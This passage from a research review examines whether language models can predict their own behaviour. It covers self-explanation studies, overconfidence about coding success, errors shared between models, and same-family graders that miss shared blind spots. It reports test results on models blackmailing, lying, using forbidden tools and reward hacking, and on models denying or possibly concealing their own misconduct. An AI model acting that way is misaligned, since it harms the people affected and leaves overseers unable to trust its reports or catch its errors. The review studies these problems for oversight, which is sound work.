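The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two details, except in the dilemmas, which they handled separately. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as predictors. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%.

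Any sensible explanation might have helped, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gain for each kind of explanation.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
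| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |

The models' own explanations helped more than another model's in every family, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. But another model's explanation still gave about 90% of the benefit. The difference was 1.7 to 4.3 points in normalized gain. Because the predictors seem to have been wrong in roughly 30% of cases without an explanation, that is only about 0.5 to 1.3 points of accuracy.

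Part of the difference may arise because a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can draw on that reasoning in its explanation, while the outsider can't see it. Gemma 3 is the only family in the table that doesn't reason first, so it gives the clearest comparison, and it has the smallest difference.

Similarity could explain the rest. Two models can give the same answer about one patient for different reasons, and the outsider's explanation may reflect its own reasons rather than the target's. Mayne and colleagues excluded explanations from the target's own family, so they did not test whether explanations from a closely related model would work just as well.

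Developers also have reason to be cautious about explanations of moral choices, because the normalized gain was only 6% for moral dilemmas, compared with 43% for diabetes cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Across the models, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

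### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen and Llama predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own. The team started from odd behaviour on real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B misread what a piece of code would return. After the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30.

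They turned such experiments into claims that an edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. For each target, they trained both models on the same 23,944 claims and tested them on more than 1,000 new ones. Each model saw the original conversation before judging a claim.

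Claude Opus 4.8 saw only the conversation and had no training on either target, but it predicted about as well as the trained models. Much of the predictable behaviour could therefore be predicted from the text. In a related test on Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus three tools for interpreting the target's activations. Its AUROC was 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. If the activations contained useful information that the text did not, these tools did not help Opus use it.

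Training a model to predict its own behaviour can change that behaviour, so the researchers also trained a version of Qwen with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but this version predicted no better.

### Training models to describe their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, reached the opposite conclusion. They call the idea that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than other models can the Privileged Access Hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list it among the core hypotheses of research on models' internal mechanisms. Li and colleagues trained models on three tasks:

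- describing what kind of text activates a given internal feature of the target, such as names of cities
- predicting how the target's output changes when researchers replace some of its activations
- predicting how the target's answer changes when they remove part of the prompt, such as a hint that the answer is B

They report an advantage for the target on all three tasks. For the first, they fed a feature of Llama 3.1 8B directly into the model that had to describe it. The table gives two scores out of 100, one for how closely descriptions of new features matched reference descriptions, and one for how well descriptions of the target's full activations on ordinary text predicted where the described pattern would appear.

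| Model giving the description | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target beat Qwen and the much larger Llama 70B, so general ability doesn't explain its score. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the target, did equally well. The 70B model did worse mainly because it represents information in a different format. When the researchers first trained a layer to translate the target's activations into that format ("alignment" in the table), the 70B model closed most of the gap on new features and more than half of it on full activations. These results fit Lindsey's account of access to learned abstractions and show that closely related models can share that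 access.

### Why the results differ

The studies gave their outside models different amounts of information. Mayne and colleagues gave theirs one of the target's answers and no other record of its behaviour. The untrained models that predict each other in Introspect-Bench had no such record either. Karvonen and colleagues trained their outside model on as many claims about the target as the target received, and the outside model's disadvantage disappeared. Records of a model's behaviour may therefore make up for whatever small advantage it has in explaining itself.

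That can't explain the conflict with Li and colleagues, who also trained their outsiders. Their hint-removal task is a narrow version of judging edits to a prompt, and according to Karvonen and colleagues, both teams used the same pair of models for it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none in a similar test with GPT-4o and a larger Llama. Or a model may have to learn the target's general habits before it can benefit from private information. Those habits are quick to learn when every question is about a hint, but may take far more than 24,000 examples when the questions cover all kinds of behaviour. If so, more training data should eventually produce an advantage.

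The behaviours tested also differ in how much private knowledge could help predict them. Binder and colleagues found their clearest advantage on details such as the second letter of the next animal in a list, where many answers are equally good and the prompt doesn't determine the model's choice. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims about such unstable details from their main test set, such as the claim that a small edit would change a character's name from Sarah to Anna. They kept behaviours with a coherent cause, which a careful outsider is more likely to find in the text. Their general conclusions also held without this filtering, so the filtering is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

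Agreement between models could also hide any advantage a model has in predicting itself. Qwen and Llama may respond alike to most edits, in which case each can predict the other by predicting itself. Blandfort and Pawar removed what models have in common and found no sign that asking a model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, captured what was distinctive about its behaviour. But their models had no training in self-prediction. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs, but report results for all claims together. Scoring the trained models only on edits that affect Qwen and Llama differently would show whether agreement is hiding an advantage.

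## How shared weights and shared biases distort self-prediction

A forecaster that shares the target's weights can predict what the target will say, but it is poorly suited to judging whether the target is right. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions with five options each and gets 70 right. A copy of the model, differing only in random sampling, repeats 68 of the right answers and 27 of the 30 wrong ones. A second model is equally accurate, but its errors are independent of the target's.

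The target and the independent model are both right on 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49 questions and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9. On those 9, they choose the same one of the four wrong options a quarter of the time, which adds about 2 matching answers. The developer uses each model's answers to forecast the target's and treats every disagreement as a warning that the target may be wrong.

| | Copy | Independent model |
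|---|---|---|
| Target's answers predicted, of 100 | 95 | 51 |
| Errors exposed, of 30 | 3 | 28 |
| Correct answers wrongly doubted, of 70 | 2 | 21 |
| Errors among the answers that pass | 28% | 4% |

The copy predicts the target's answers far better than the independent model does, but it is nearly useless for finding the target's mistakes. The target is wrong 30% of the time overall and 28% of the time when the copy agrees with it. When the independent model agrees with it, the target is wrong only 4% of the time, but the independent model also disagrees with 21 correct answers.

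When a copy of a model forecasts the original's conduct, such as whether it will give in to pushback, the copy only has to predict what the original will do. Forecasting success also requires judging whether those actions will work, and the copy has the same gaps in its knowledge as the original.

### Overconfidence about success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models judge the work of their own copies. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success, either before the attempt, when it could read only the task and the existing code, or afterwards, when it could see the finished patch.

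| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Before the attempt, Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

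Seeing the patch did not help the models tell successes from failures. It may have made them worse at it, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on an exact name in another program's code. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a patch that looked sound but failed.

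Shared weights can't fully explain the overconfidence, because models were also overconfident about each other's patches. GPT rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Before attempting the tasks, the three models, each from a different company, predicted the same outcome for 87% of them, and only 13% of those unanimous predictions were correct.

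Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so the instruction did not help it tell them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad patches, but the differences were not statistically significant. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates to fit known outcomes reduced its error to 0.01, but this requires a record of those outcomes.

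Similar results come from a wider range of models on easier tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Overconfidence fell steadily with capability among the Claude models but showed no trend among the Llama or GPT models.

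Models remained overconfident even after experiencing failure. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in turn, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. After eight contracts, every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still learned to decline about half the contracts, which raised its profits, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even.

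The two studies found conflicting changes in confidence during long tasks. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. Barkan and colleagues questioned the model during its own run, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate copy that had read the record so far. That may explain the conflict, but the models and tasks also differed. In both studies, Claude's estimates became worse at separating successes from failures as the work went on.

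Overconfidence varies by model and setting. The forum report *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a game in which a model could answer a hard question or pass it to a teammate. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too many questions themselves, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed on too many. The correlation between a model's decision to answer and its earlier success on the same question never exceeded 0.32. Models therefore have a weak but usable sense of what they know, and they differ in how cautiously they act on it.

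The same report tests whether a model can use its weights to anticipate its own answer. The prompt repeats a multiple-choice question, tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, and asks for a different one without revealing the earlier answer. Several newer models changed their answers more often with this prompt than with one saying only that the earlier answer had been lost. The effect was limited, and some models may have produced it by answering more randomly.

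### The flattering bias

Models overestimate their own success and underestimate their own misconduct. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much of the underestimate comes from asking about the model itself rather than a generic agent. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models given a description of the test predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than their answers to the generic-agent question (95% confidence interval 11 to 19). The difference was 9 points when the models saw the exact test items.

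Naming the model raised forecasts of exam accuracy, where a high rate reflects well on the model, by 7 points. It had little effect on forecasts of demographic bias, which can go in either direction. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

The table shows the average forecast minus the true rate, in percentage points, when the models had only a description.

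| Test | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | −33 | −17 |
| Airline agent breaking booking policy | −12 | −5 |
| Abandoning a correct answer | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking on an exam | −2 | +31 |

A bias like this can make the forecast rates wrong without changing their ranking. If the true rates in three situations are 20%, 30% and 50%, and a model underestimates each by 15 points, it reports 5%, 15% and 35%. The correlation with the true rates is still 1, but the reported rates average 18% instead of 33%.

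The reports preserve the ranking only while they stay above zero. If the true rates are 5%, 10% and 30%, the same bias produces reported rates of 0%, 0% and 15%, which no longer distinguish the first two situations. The flat denials about forbidden tools could not be ranked.

The generic-agent question reduces the average bias but does not make the forecasts more accurate. With only a description, the average bias across all nine tests shrank from −19 points to −7, and with the exact items it shrank from −9 to −2. The average absolute error rose slightly in both cases. Overestimates on some tests offset underestimates on others in the average bias, but both add to the absolute error. The generic-agent question is therefore less likely to give false reassurance, even though its forecasts are no more accurate.

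The two questions also rank the conditions differently, so their answers differ by more than the bias in self-prediction. A developer can't correct self-reports by adding a fixed amount, because the necessary correction ranges from 2 points for reward hacking to 42 for forbidden tools.

### The fixed-point problem

A developer might try to improve a model's self-reports by fine-tuning it on records of its own behaviour. But the same weights produce both the reports and the behaviour, so training that changes one can change the other.

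1. The developer measures the original model, M₀, and finds that it shows a behaviour 40% of the time.
2. Fine-tuning M₀ on that record produces M₁, which reports a rate of 40%.
3. The developer measures M₁ and finds that its rate is now 30%. Its report describes M₀.
4. Fine-tuning M₀ on the new record produces M₂, which reports 30% but shows the behaviour 25% of the time.
5. The developer repeats the process until a model's behaviour matches the record used to train it.

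If G(M) is the model that results from fine-tuning M₀ on the behaviour of M, the developer is looking for a model M\* that satisfies

M\* = G(M\*)

This is a fixed point, where another round would change nothing. In the example, each new rate is 10% plus half the recorded rate, so the gap between report and behaviour halves every round and the rate settles at 20%. If each new rate were instead 70% minus the recorded rate, the rate would alternate between 40% and 30%, and every report would describe the previous version of the model. Even when the process settles and the reports become accurate, the model behaves differently from the original.

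Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of training with four open models, using records from 151 categories of yes-or-no questions that were separate from the nine tests. The models learned how often they answered "yes" to groups of similar questions. The researchers then scored them on how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no", which varies more between models than the "yes" rate does. For this, they measured each model's behaviour again after training, on 40 categories left out of training, and compared the model's predictions with the new measurements.

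| Model | Correlation before training | Correlation after training | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting how their behaviour varied between categories. But predictions can correlate highly with behaviour even when their levels are out of date, and Llama's behaviour moved by 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama's predictions partly describe the model as it was before training.

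The researchers compared the models before and after training on four of the nine tests and found no broad improvement. Self-reports of demographic bias improved most clearly, but partly because training made the models' behaviour more typical. The cross-model mean, which uses no information from the target model, often became a better predictor too. Subtracting that improvement leaves a gain in correlation of 0.29 for Gemma and 0.14 for DeepSeek. Llama and Qwen also gained, but their measurements on this test were too noisy to pass the study's filter. Self-reports of exam accuracy and sycophancy did not improve consistently across the models, although DeepSeek's correlation for sycophancy rose from 0.06 to 0.29.

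Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used, with 30,000 questions about properties of the model's next response. The first results column below shows accuracy at predicting single responses in new categories. The other two show average correlations with behaviour rates across whichever of the nine tests the researchers scored.

| Model | Single responses | Self-report of rates | Rates predicted from exact items |
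|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

The models learned to predict their next response but not how they tend to behave. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is because the computation that produces a response already contains information about it, so training only has to teach the model to report that information. A behaviour rate depends on many separate responses and may not be represented in any one computation, so the model would have to memorize it. This explanation would also fit the experiment in which GPT-4o's forecasts of single answers partly followed a change in its behaviour. Nobody has tested it by looking inside the trained models.

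### Errors that different models share

Models from different developers have different weights but learn from much of the same text, so their errors overlap less than the copy's and more than the independent model's in the opening example.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using published answers from two leaderboards.

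| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after controlling for company and architecture. A developer can't always tell from the outside which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

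This measure leaves out how often two models fail on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, capture both kinds of similarity in a score called CAPA. It compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

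If the models' accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and each question has *k* options, the chance agreement is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1). In the opening example, that is 0.49 + 0.09/4 = 0.51. The copy agrees with the target 95% of the time, so its CAPA is about 0.90, while the independent model's is 0. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their final choices.

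Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions seemed to explain little of this trend. Errors in the answer key could explain part of it, because two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question count as making the same mistake, and accurate models would do this more often. Both studies predate today's leading models, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

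Similarity between models makes some forecasts easier. For example, the cross-model mean works because models tend to misbehave in the same situations. But as models become more alike, a second model's approval becomes weaker evidence that the first is right.

### Graders from the target's family

Shared errors are particularly hard to notice when a model grades the behaviour being forecast. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the same questions and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

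Judges tended to accept a larger share of answers from models more similar to themselves, with a correlation that averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, so some of that correlation reflects accuracy rather than bias. After controlling for the model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Kim and colleagues found the same problem on the leaderboards, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company.

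Checking a forecast after release won't reveal this bias if the same grader labels both the simulated and the real responses, because a shared blind spot lowers both measured rates. Comparisons between successive models can also mislead, because if a newer model shares more of the grader's blind spots than its predecessor, its measured rate falls even though it behaves no better.

OpenAI's graders come from the same family as the models they grade, so this risk applies to its forecasts, though the size of the effect is unknown. The judges in these two studies had to know the right answer to a factual question, but a grader looking for a lie about tools can compare the model's claims with the transcript, which may depend less on shared knowledge.

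As a partial precaution, Blandfort and Pawar had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite grade most of the models' open-ended responses and GPT-5.4 nano grade Gemini's, so that no model graded itself. But a grader from another family may share the same blind spot. In an invented example, 100 responses contain a lie, and two graders both miss the same 40. Of the other 60, the first grader finds 48 and the second finds 45, with 36 in common. The second grader has found 75% of the first one's cases. If their misses were independent, it would also have found about 75% of all the lies, so the estimated total would be 45/0.75 = 60, which leaves out the 40 that both graders missed.

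Human labels could expose the shared blind spot if people also label responses that no grader flagged. This takes a lot of work for rare behaviours. At a true rate of 200 per 100,000, people would have to read about 5,000 random responses to find 10 cases.

### Ignorance or misreporting

When a model predicts that it would never do something it often does, it may be mistaken or deliberately concealing the truth. A developer needs to know which, because better records of the model's behaviour could correct a mistake, but a model that misreports on purpose could do so when the answer matters most. In intermediate cases, training may have taught the model to deny misconduct regardless of the facts, or the model may sincerely repeat a description of AI assistants that it learned from text.

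The tests by Blandfort and Pawar provide some evidence that models hold back information. Models that flatly denied using forbidden tools gave varied, partly accurate answers when asked about AI agents in general. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward hacking rate of 75% when given a short description of the behaviour, but 0% when the question spelled out that it meant choosing a wrong answer for points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's prediction fell from 44% to 8%. The extra explanation should have made the question easier, so the drop seems to reflect how bad the behaviour sounded.

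However, the knowledge the models withheld seems to have been about AI systems in general. Each model's answers to the generic-agent question fit other models' behaviour about as well as its own. When asked about each other by name, the six smaller models also denied that any of them would use forbidden tools. A general habit of denying that AI systems misbehave would explain this, whereas a bias only in a model's own favour would not.

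Researchers had asked models how many of several behaviours applied to them, so that a model could admit to one without naming it, but this revealed no self-knowledge. Changing the wording did little better. When the question was in slang and added that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick gave informative answers about forbidden tools, with a correlation of 0.47. The other models tested gave only denials or noise in response to the same prompt.

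Models' overconfidence about coding looks more like ignorance than exaggeration. In the contract game, Barkan and colleagues found that the models decided roughly as if they believed their stated chances of success, even though this lost them money. If they had known their real chances and only exaggerated them, they would have declined more contracts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each model gave its estimate and its decision in the same conversation and may have just kept the two consistent.

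None of these tests can rule out a model that conceals the same facts every time. Blandfort and Pawar point out that the same transcript could come from such a model, from one that invents its answers, or from one that sincerely repeats a secondhand description. They propose training a probe to predict a model's behaviour rates from its internal activations. If the probe revealed information specific to that model and missing from its answers, ignorance would be a less likely explanation. Researchers would still have to find out whether the model could use that information when answering and whether it was deliberately withholding it.
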